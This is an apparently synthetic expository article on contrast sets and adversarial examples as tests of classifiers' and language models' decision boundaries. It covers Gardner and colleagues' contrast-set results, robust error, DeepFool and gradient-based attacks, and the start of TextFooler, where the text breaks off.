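# Contrast sets and adversarial examples as tests of a model's decision boundary

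## Two boundaries and two kinds of small edit

Contrast sets and adversarial examples test machine-learning models by making small changes to a test item. A contrast set is a group of edits that change the item's correct answer, which people write without consulting a model. An adversarial example usually keeps the same correct answer, and people find it by searching for an edit that changes a particular model's output. Researchers use both to study a model's decision boundary, which is how the model divides all possible inputs by label.

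The underlying idea comes from linguistics, where a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat". The term has been in use since at least 1946. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that barely perceptible changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues introduced contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), writing them for ten existing datasets.

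### Labels, distance and the two boundaries

A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. The correct label, called the oracle label or gold label, comes from the task's definition or from human judges. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the classifier as a function $f$ and the oracle as a function $\mathcal{O}$ on the same inputs. Their oracle can also return a "garbage" value for inputs that people cannot label, such as an image with no digit in a digit-reading task. The classifier makes an error wherever $\mathcal{O}(x)$ is a real label and $f(x)$ differs from it.

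Gardner and colleagues define a decision boundary as a partition, meaning the set of all inputs paired with their labels, $\{(x, y)\}$. This definition covers text as well as images. The usual picture of a boundary, a line or surface with a different label on each side, suits images because pixel values vary smoothly, but it suits sentences poorly because no sentence lies exactly halfway between "captivating" and "mind numbing". The two definitions are equivalent where inputs vary continuously.

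A task and a model each give such a partition of the same inputs. The oracle's labels define the true boundary, and the model's predicted labels define the model's boundary. An ordinary test set compares the two boundaries at whatever points it contains, while a test that uses small edits compares them around a single test item, the pivot. The true boundary near a pivot $x$ is $\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$, the set of all inputs $x'$ whose distance from $x$ is less than some limit $\varepsilon$, each paired with its correct label $y'$.

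Simple choices of the distance $d$ do not match differences in meaning. For images, the usual choice is a norm, which combines the pixel differences into a single number. Tramèr and colleagues edited a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways. They replaced the bird with a pineapple in one version and added random noise of exactly the same Euclidean norm in the other. By that measure, the two edited images are equally far from the original.

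One can measure the size of a text edit by counting changed words or comparing numerical representations of the sentences. Gardner and colleagues use no formula and let experts judge what is similar but meaningfully different. An edit can also be called small because it barely changes the meaning, even if it changes much of the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on paraphrases and excludes any that share 80% or more of their words with the original question. The remaining paraphrases differ more from the original in wording than many one-word edits that reverse a sentence's meaning.

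### The boundary of a language model

A language model writes text and has no fixed list of labels, so the simplest way to define a decision boundary for it is to force it to choose between classes. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, put labelled examples in the prompt, gave each class its own token, and took the class token with the highest next-token score as the prediction. They then queried models on a 50-by-50 grid of inputs with two numerical features. Even where a straight line separated the true classes, the models of 2024, including GPT-4o, produced fragmented regions. Shuffling the examples also moved the boundary, so the boundary depends on the prompt as well as the model.

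In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a more natural task, asking models whether a person of a given age and education earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They queried all 1,920 possible inputs, so they had the model's whole boundary. Across fifty rewordings of the prompt, the predictions of Llama 3.3 70B were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. This does not overturn the 2024 result, because abstract coordinates are very different inputs from people's ages and education.

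For free text, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, treat every possible output as a separate class. The boundary is then the set of prompts for which two different outputs tie as the most probable. Nobody can compute it exactly because there are too many regions. For a Qwen-3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, they put the number at about $10^{169,790}$, so they estimate the boundary from a limited number of sampled outputs.

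Most of those regions make no difference to whether an answer is right. For example, "Positive" and "The review is positive" are different outputs that give the same answer. Tests of language models therefore usually sort outputs into a few labels. Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer in mathematics. When the prompt is fixed and outputs are sorted this way, a language model has the same kind of boundary as a classifier.

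### Four edits of one film review

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, without unnecessary changes. One reviewer called *Election* "a highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama". A worker changed this to "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing".

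In this example, the original phrase is the pivot, and a hypothetical classifier correctly labels it positive. The table compares the worker's revision with three invented edits, and the predictions are also invented.

| | Model still predicts positive | Model now predicts negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Oracle label still positive** | "a *very* fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama": correct | "a highly fascinating and thoroughly *riveting* thriller-drama": oversensitivity |
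| **Oracle label now negative** | "a *hardly* fascinating and *scarcely* captivating thriller-drama": overstability | "a highly *expected* and thoroughly *mind numbing* thriller-drama": correct |

Oversensitivity is changing the output when the correct answer has not changed, because the model's boundary runs between the pivot and the edit but the true boundary does not. Overstability is keeping the output when the correct answer has changed, because only the true boundary runs between them. A classifier that mostly counted favourable adjectives would make the overstable error in the table, because the edit keeps both "fascinating" and "captivating".

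One model can make both errors. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested systems that answered technical-support messages, using some edits that should change the reply and some that should not. They scored replies by how well the technical verbs matched those in a reference reply. For one system, machine-generated paraphrases of the message lowered the score from 5.94 to 4.25. When the main verb was negated instead (for example, changing "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee"), the score was 6.06, so the system still gave replies that suited the original message.

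Much newer models have the same two weaknesses. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models under word-level changes. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) found that only 54% of generated programs changed when an edit changed the programming task.

Researchers do not use these terms uniformly. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to a paragraph and called the models it misled overstable. By the definition above, the error is oversensitivity, because the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. Jia and Liang were describing the cause of the error, which is that the model does not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

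The table is also simpler than most real cases, because it has two labels and a pivot that the model classifies correctly. With three labels, a changed prediction can still be wrong. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Kaushik and colleagues give the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" and the hypothesis "Students are indoors", which is an entailment. A worker edited the example to put the students on the soccer field, which changed the label to contradiction. A model that changes its prediction from entailment to neutral has responded to the edit but is still wrong.

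If the model was wrong about the pivot, a changed prediction after a label-keeping edit may be a correction. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) examined changes to the labels and order of answer options. In one comparison, eleven answers changed. Five changes were new errors, five corrected an earlier error, and one replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer. Four answers also changed when the researchers sent the original prompt again, so the edit may not have caused all eleven changes.

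Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In Faghih and colleagues' tests of 13 models, paraphrasing typically changed overall accuracy by at most five percentage points, but for some models up to 23% of questions switched between correct and incorrect. Distinguishing oversensitivity from overstability therefore requires the oracle label and the prediction for both the pivot and the edit.

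### Choosing the edit

The film-review table would be the same however the edits were found. A person might have written "riveting" without thinking about any classifier, or a program might have tried synonyms one after another until the classifier's output flipped. The sentence and the error are the same, but the evidence is different. An edit written without such a search is one draw from the edits that somebody thought of, and many such edits together give an error rate. A searched edit shows that at least one error exists near the pivot, but gives little information about how common such errors are.

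Jia and Liang measured how much it matters to search for the sentence that hurts a model most. For each question, crowd workers approved up to five distracting sentences that did not change the correct answer. One version of the test tried all of them on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer, and another picked one at random. Averaged over four models, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.7 to 31.3 with the worst sentence and to about 43 with a random one. Both versions drew on the same sentences, so the 12-point difference comes from the search alone.

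Whether an edit changes the correct label does not depend on the model. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes preserving meaning as "a property of the perturbation, not the model". Classifying edits by whether they change the label and by how they are chosen gives four tests.

| | Chosen without regard to a model's errors | Found by searching for a model's errors |
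|---|---|---|
| **Oracle label kept** | Paraphrase test | Adversarial perturbation |
| **Oracle label changed** | Contrast set | Invariance-based adversarial example |

In the film-review case, swapping "highly" for "very" belongs in a paraphrase test. When the program searches for a synonym that flips the classifier's prediction, the result is an adversarial perturbation. The crowd worker's "mind numbing" version could go into a contrast set. Searching negative rewrites for one that the classifier still labels positive would produce an invariance-based adversarial example, which might be "hardly fascinating".

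Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. Adversarial perturbations and contrast sets sit at opposite corners of the grid because they differ both in how the edit affects the label and in how the edit is chosen. A model's scores on the two tests can therefore differ for either reason, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

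Tests do not always fit into one cell. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases for Faghih and colleagues and was also one of the models they tested, though nobody selected paraphrases because a model had failed on them. An edit counts as an invariance-based adversarial example if it changes the oracle label but not the model's prediction, whether or not anyone queried a model to find it. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would lead people to relabel an image of a digit, and only afterwards tried the edited images on several models, so they chose their edits as the writers of a contrast set do.

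Some adversarial tests don't fit in the grid. A person can write new film reviews, checking the classifier's answer to each, until one fools it. Such a review has no pivot, so there is no earlier label or prediction to keep or change, and the classifier's answer is just right or wrong. Gardner and colleagues treat datasets made with a model in the loop as a separate line of work. They kept models out of their own editing because items written against one model can be biased towards that model's failures.

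## Contrast sets: label-changing edits written without a model

Gardner and colleagues designed contrast sets to address a weakness of ordinary test sets. Dataset builders usually collect one large set of examples and split it at random into training and test data. If their collection method misses certain kinds of input, both parts lack them. A model can then learn a rule that fails on those inputs and still score well, because the test data contains almost none of them.

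They call these missing regions systematic gaps. For example, Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that in SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in contradictions but almost never in entailment examples. A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "cat", and it would usually be right on SNLI's test set. It would be wrong about the premise "A black cat is asleep" and the hypothesis "A cat is asleep", but the test set contains hardly any items like that.

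DROP, a reading dataset whose questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic over a paragraph, also has gaps. The most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2. Questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph, so a model can often answer them without working out dates.

Gardner and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes of points on a plane. The true boundary between them is winding, but a much simpler one can separate the points in a sample that leaves out some regions. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, and nobody can fill every gap in a space as large as language. Gardner and colleagues therefore add examples only close to individual test items.

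Small edits suit this purpose because they change the correct answer while keeping most of the item's wording, including any misleading cues. If a model relies on a cue the edit leaves in place, it will give both versions the same answer, so it must get one of them wrong.

### Contrast consistency

Gardner and colleagues call the true boundary near a pivot $x$ the local decision boundary. A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample of its labelled inputs $(x', y')$, typically one in which the edited items have a different label from the pivot. A model is consistent on $C(x)$ if its prediction $\hat{y}$ is correct for every item:

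$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for all } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

A model's contrast consistency on a dataset is the share of contrast sets for which this holds. The definition doesn't specify whether $C(x)$ includes the pivot, but the published scores count it. The formula in *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021), a paper on generating contrast sets automatically, also counts it. When answers are stretches of text, as in DROP, both papers count an answer as correct if its F1 score reaches roughly 0.8.

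A contrast set for NLVR2 shows why consistency should include the pivot. In this dataset, a model predicts whether a sentence is true of two photographs. The pivot sentence, which is true of its photographs, describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, "face to face in one image". The experts wrote three false versions by changing the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", and "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". They made a fourth false item by keeping the sentence and changing the photographs. A model that answered "false" to everything would get all four edits right and miss only the pivot. Its accuracy on the five items would be 80%, but its consistency would be zero. A model that could not count might miss only the "three" version and get the same two scores.

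Consistency depends partly on accuracy. Suppose each pivot has one edit, and a model gets a share $a$ of the pivots and a share $b$ of the edits right. Its consistency can be no higher than the smaller of $a$ and $b$, and no lower than $a + b - 1$. Where it falls in that range depends on how often the model gets both the pivot and its edit wrong. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) proposed relative consistency, which compares a model's consistency with the values that equally accurate models could have. A relative consistency of 100% means the model is as consistent as its accuracy allows.

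### How experts wrote the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast sets. These experts first list the phenomena the dataset should test. For a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of sentences, the list might include how prepositional phrases attach to other words. They then sample pivots from the test set, edit each one according to the list, and give the result its correct label.

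For DROP, the experts edited questions and passages by adding reasoning steps, inverting meanings (for example, changing "shortest" to "longest"), or changing the order of events. They could change the order by swapping the events in the question or the passage, or by altering the dates. In MATRES, where a model predicts which of two events came first, editing a single word could change the label. One pivot concerns an astronaut who followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events.

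Some teams had other people check the labels. For PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of arguments for and against debatable claims, one annotator negated each claim and two others judged which side the argument now supported. Edits took one to three minutes each for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each because the annotator had to find a new phrase that sounded natural and then annotate the grammar again.

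Not every edit changes the label. Another version of the astronaut sentence begins with "Once Colonel Collins was picked", which changes the order in which the events are mentioned but not the order in which they happened. In Quoref, where questions depend on identifying whom a pronoun refers to, the experts sometimes only inserted sentences between the pronoun and the name. A model can fail on such items through oversensitivity and on the label-changing items through overstability, and the overall scores combine both kinds of error.

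Gardner and colleagues recommended using experts partly because they considered it difficult to explain a dataset's intended phenomena to crowd workers. Programs can paraphrase or swap words by rule, but changing an item's true label usually requires a program that can already do the task.

### The case against a model in the loop

The experts also worked without looking at any model's answers. If an annotator tried each draft on a parser and kept only those it got wrong, the parser's score on the finished set would depend on how long the annotator persisted, and a parser with different weaknesses might score well on the same set. Gardner and colleagues add that merely seeing outputs while editing creates "subtle, undesirable biases", even if the annotator discards nothing.

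Experts may use a model only before annotation starts, when they can run it on a handful of trial edits to find out which phenomena are worth their time. If they drop the phenomena that the model handles well, the finished set will lean towards that model's weaknesses, even though nobody tested any particular item on it.

Experts who write edits without running a model may still be influenced by what they have read about its failures. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues recommend publishing contrast sets together with a new dataset, before anyone has trained models on it. Their own ten contrast sets did not meet this standard because the datasets already existed. Some pivots had also been selected using models, since DROP and Quoref excluded questions that baseline models answered correctly. The new edits did not have to pass this filter.

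Adversarial examples are "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets because they are constructed to fool a model and their edits preserve the label. Since contrast-set edits change the label, a low score on them is not evidence that a model changes its prediction in response to edits that should not matter.

Language models can now write the edits. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for DROP and for CondaQA, a dataset about negation. Researchers in natural language processing often preferred the generated edits to the human ones because the generated edits followed the guidelines more closely. But the generated sets were generally easier. On DROP questions with an added reasoning step, GPT-4o's consistency was 34% with human-written items and 60% with generated ones. The ranking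 of models also changed on CondaQA, where Llama 3.3 70B fell from the most consistent of five models to the least.

In this case nobody selected items because a model failed on them, and the bias favoured the models. Tang and Qu (2026) found in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* that using language models only to check items can have a similar effect.

### Scores on ten datasets

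For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues trained one model, at or near the best available in 2020, on the original training data. They left contrast sets out of training because the models could have learned new shortcuts from them. The table gives the scores on the original test items and the edited items, and the share of contrast sets in which the model got every item right, including the pivot.

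| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
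| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on pronouns | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| English parsing | What does a prepositional phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

In each row, the score falls from the original items to the edited ones. The rows are not directly comparable with each other because DROP and Quoref use F1, ROPES and MC-TACO require an exact match, and the number of edits per pivot ranges from one to almost five (in BoolQ).

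On IMDb, BERT's accuracy was 9.6 points lower on the edited reviews than on the originals. Each review has one edit with the opposite label, so when BERT got exactly one of the two right, it had given both the same label. Its two accuracies and its consistency (the share of pairs with both versions right) imply that this happened for about 22% of the pairs. The consistency is about as low as the two accuracies allow, so BERT almost never got both versions wrong. Nearly all of its mistakes were therefore failures to change its prediction when the sentiment changed.

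DROP had the largest fall, 25.7 points. Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the edited items by type to see where MTMSN, the model they tested, failed. Its F1 was 67.5 on questions with added reasoning steps, 53.2 on questions with inverted meanings, and 47.3 on items with reordered events. The groups are small, but the scores suggest that the added steps, which made some questions harder, were not the main cause of the fall. MTMSN did worst on the reordered items, where the original data had let models use the order of the paragraph as a shortcut.

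### What the parser ignored

The parsing test isolates the decision of whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to the noun "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to the verb "demanded". An annotator made 150 such pairs, half starting from a phrase that belonged to the verb and half from one that belonged to the noun.

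The parser attached 64.7% of the original phrases and 46.0% of the edited ones correctly, but got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its errors on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 30%. It got exactly one right in about 76% of pairs, as happens when a parser attaches the phrase the same way in both sentences. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it was "almost always unable" to use the content of the phrase, which is a little strong, since it switched correctly in about one pair in six.

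The most likely explanation, which they give, is that the parser had a fixed preference for each combination of verb, noun and preposition. In "demanded talks with", it attached "with" to whichever word it usually went with, and the words that followed had little effect. The true boundary separates "demanded talks with local US commanders" from "demanded talks with great urgency", but in most pairs the parser's boundary left both sentences on the same side.

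Ordinary tests gave little sign of this. The same type of parser attached 95.7% of words correctly on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. A sequence such as "demanded talks with" is rare, so a random test set will seldom contain it twice with different attachments. Accuracy on the edited sentences alone would not have revealed the fixed preference either. A parser could score 46% by guessing. The evidence against guessing is that the right and wrong answers so often came in pairs.

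### Were the edits simply harder?

A lower score could also mean that the edited items were harder or had wrong labels. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets. For each dataset, they answered at least 100 original items and one edited version of each item.

| Dataset | People, original items | People, edited items | People's fall | Model's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
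| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

Extra difficulty explains almost none of the model's drop on IMDb, but it may explain a good part of the drop on Quoref, where people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1. Gardner and colleagues describe human performance as comparable on original and contrast items, which fits the other three datasets better than Quoref.

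The authors were the test subjects. None of them answered items they had written, but all were experts in language tasks and knew what a contrast set was, so the scores show only that specialists can answer the items. The check also left out DROP, MC-TACO and parsing, the three datasets on which model performance fell most.

It measured accuracy but not consistency, so it provides no human figure to compare with 17.3% or 39.0%. On CondaQA, people answered 91.9% of the original questions correctly and were right about all four versions of a passage 81.6% of the time, according to Gill and colleagues. Perfect consistency is therefore too high a standard. But o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, still scored well below people, with 72.4% accuracy and 45.9% consistency.

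### Later models on the same sets

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested Flan-T5-11B on the 2020 text datasets, except the parsing one. Consistency was considerably higher than in 2020 on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but it was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, higher scores on the standard task did not reliably come with higher consistency. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not raise consistency on any dataset. The problem had largely disappeared for sentiment, and the best classifier they trained labelled 95.7% of the edited IMDb reviews correctly.

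DROP remained difficult for longer. Gill and colleagues measured 53.5% consistency for o3-mini and 35.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, using a few examples in the prompt. MTMSN, which was trained specifically on DROP, had reached 39.0% five years earlier. o3-mini's F1 on the original questions was about four points higher than MTMSN's, but its consistency was more than fourteen points higher, so the standard score understated the improvement. Both newer models are well behind those of late 2026.

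### Limits of the method

If the labels are right, an error on a contrast set proves that the model's boundary differs from the true one near that pivot. The two can still differ there when the model scores perfectly, because experts label only a few of the many nearby inputs. Adding an item to $C(x)$ can never raise consistency, so measured consistency is an upper bound on consistency over the whole neighbourhood. Gardner and colleagues point out that ordinary and adversarial test sets also cannot prove that the boundaries agree.

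Experts choose edits that they find interesting, and these may be harder than a typical nearby input, so accuracy on the edited items is not a bound of this kind. A model that gets 54% of them right might do better or worse across the whole neighbourhood.

The neighbourhood also has no fixed size, because the experts judged which edits were small. Some NLVR2 edits replace a single word, while one IMDb edit makes about half a dozen changes to turn a positive review negative. A model might fail on the larger kind of edit at a distance from the original input where the single-word edits did not test it.

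The choice of phenomena matters at least as much. The parsing set covers only ambiguity in prepositional phrases, so its 17.3% does not measure parsing in general. Its pivots are also unusual sentences, because the annotator could edit only a small fraction of the candidates. Before any editing, the parser was correct on 64.7% of these phrases, compared with 79% of prepositions overall. BoolQ's questions, by contrast, come from people's Google searches, so the experts had no clear set of intended phenomena to list.

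Another team would find it hard to repeat the experts' choices. When Gill and colleagues asked for the DROP instructions, they learned that the instructions had been loose because the people who devised the edits also wrote them. The published file does not record the type of each edit, and Gill and colleagues could not reliably identify the inverted meanings from the text. A second team starting from the same DROP pivots could easily write edits of a different difficulty, which would change a model's consistency.

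## Adversarial perturbations: label-preserving edits found by searching a model

To find an adversarial perturbation, a program keeps making small changes to an input until a particular model's prediction changes. If the correct answer has stayed the same, the model has made an oversensitivity error. The writers of a contrast set, by comparison, work without a model.

### The definition and robust error

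In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input that somebody constructs so that the model's label differs from the oracle's. Testing for this directly would mean having a person label every candidate, and a search may try thousands. Researchers therefore usually work with a narrower definition, which Tramèr and colleagues set out formally. It starts from an input $x$ that the model labels correctly, so that $f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x) = y$. Another input $x^*$ is an adversarial example if

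$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Neither condition includes the oracle; the definition instead assumes that $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$ for every input within the size bound $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compare this assumption to replacing a human labeller with a rule that "copies labels from nearby points".

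The assumption that a perturbation preserves the label is safest when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Digital images often store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so saving the file would erase a change much smaller than the gap between levels, and a classifier should not respond to it. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, some of the allowed changes alter the correct label, and a model that ignores them is wrong.

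The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs. The max norm is the largest change to any single value, so a max-norm bound of 8/255 allows every pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

Robust error extends the definition from one input to a whole test set:

$$\text{robust error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i+\Delta) \neq y_i]$$

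Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ test items and $y_i$ is its correct label. The maximum is 1 if any allowed perturbation $\Delta$ produces a wrong label, regardless of how many do, and 0 if none does. Robust error is the average of these values, and robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Since $\Delta$ can be zero, an item that the model gets wrong without any edit also counts as an error.

Robust error does not measure whether a model responds to edits that change the correct answer. A classifier that labelled every film review positive would never change its prediction, so on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its robust accuracy would be 50% for any $\varepsilon$, the same as its ordinary accuracy.

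For most large models, nobody can check every allowed perturbation, so researchers search for one that changes the model's prediction and count the items for which they find one. A successful search proves that the prediction can be changed, but a failed search may have missed a perturbation that works. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true value, except for models with a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

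### A linear classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier gives each input a score based on two features,

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 7,$$

and predicts positive when the score is above zero. Its decision boundary is the line where the score equals zero. The pivot $x_0 = (3, 2)$ has a score of $9 + 8 - 7 = 10$, so the prediction is positive.

The distance from a point to this line is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector $w = (3, 4)$:

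$$\frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}} = 2$$

The shortest path to the line meets it at a right angle. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the formula for the perturbation that follows this path:

$$r_* = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|^2}\,w = -\frac{10}{25}(3, 4) = (-1.2, -1.6)$$

This moves the pivot to $(1.8, 0.4)$, where the score is exactly zero. Making the perturbation 2% longer moves the point across the decision boundary to $(1.776, 0.368)$, where the score is $-0.2$ and the prediction becomes negative.

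The direction depends on the weights because they determine how fast the score falls. Lowering $x_2$ alone reaches the boundary after 2.5 units, and lowering $x_1$ alone takes 3.33. Moving in the direction $(4, -3)$ never reaches it, because raising $x_1$ adds as much to the score as lowering $x_2$ removes. The shortest route lowers both features in proportion to their weights.

The choice of norm also matters. If each feature may change by up to $\varepsilon$, lowering both by $\varepsilon$ reduces the score by $7\varepsilon$, so the score reaches the boundary at $\varepsilon \approx 1.43$. With a bound of 1.5, this pivot therefore counts as an error under the max norm but not under the Euclidean norm. A robust accuracy figure means little without both the norm and the bound.

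The calculation doesn't use the edited point's correct label, so the search would return the same perturbation whether or not the edit changed that label. If the true label is positive whenever $x_1$ is above 1, the edited point is still positive and the classifier's new prediction is wrong. But if the true boundary were at $x_1 = 1.9$, the edit would have changed the correct label and the classifier would be right to switch.

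A perturbation that changes one classifier's prediction may not change another's, even if both give the pivot the same label. For example, the classifier $g(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 - 8$ also gives the pivot a score of 10, and its boundary is also 2 units away. The perturbation made for $f$ lowers the score of $g$ only to about 0.2, so $g$ still predicts positive. Lengthening the perturbation from 2.04 to 2.1 would change both predictions. A perturbation is said to transfer if it works on a model other than the one it was made for.

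### Many small changes

Small perturbations are much more powerful on images because images have far more than two features. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear classifier with $n$ features whose weights have average size $m$. If every feature changes by $\varepsilon$ in its most damaging direction, the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$, but the max norm of the perturbation is $\varepsilon$ for any $n$.

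For an image of 784 pixels, with weights of size 0.1 and changes of 0.25, a search that chooses the sign of each change to suit the model's weights would shift the score by 19.6. With random signs, the same changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.7, which is 28 times smaller.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25. People can still read the altered images easily.

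Szegedy and colleagues had already compared searched perturbations with random noise on MNIST, the dataset these digits come from. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Searched perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that linear behaviour with many inputs was enough to make neural networks vulnerable, though a year earlier it was natural to suspect that the cause was their being so nonlinear.

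### Searching a deep network

A deep network's gradient at an input lists how quickly the score would change with each pixel value. Close to that input, the gradient can be used in place of the weights $(3, 4)$ from the linear example, because a deep network has no single set of weights that gives the shortest route to its boundary.

DeepFool uses the gradient to approximate the network with a linear classifier, then takes the shortest step to that classifier's boundary. It recalculates the gradient at the new point and repeats the process until the predicted label changes. With several classes, it steps towards whichever boundary appears closest. The perturbation it finds is usually small, but is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

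Other methods fix the bound in advance and look for an error inside it. They use the loss $L$, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test, takes many smaller steps:

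$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. If a step takes the perturbation outside $\mathcal{S}$, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest allowed point.

A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, DeepFool changed the predictions with perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's Euclidean norm. The one-step method needed about 12% on the same network, so it overestimated the distance to the decision boundary about fivefold.

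Mądry and colleagues tested whether their search was missing much stronger perturbations. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many separate perturbations with nearly the same final loss. This suggests that other gradient-based methods would not do much better, though a rare perturbation with a much higher loss could still exist.

The same search can make a model more robust. In adversarial training, researchers perturb each training image to raise the loss, keep its original label, and train the network on the result. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way in 2017. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured 61.6% for an adversarially trained network with a max-norm bound of 8/255, and 0.7% for an ordinary one. Their attack aimed at one chosen wrong class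 per image, which is harder than causing any error, so the 46% and 61.6% are not directly comparable.

### Searching over words

Words can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel value can be changed by 1/255, so a text search has to choose between whole words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a method that needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores.

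It starts by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls, which ranks the words by influence. In the review phrase "a highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama", a sentiment classifier's confidence might fall most when "captivating" is deleted and hardly at all when "a" is deleted.

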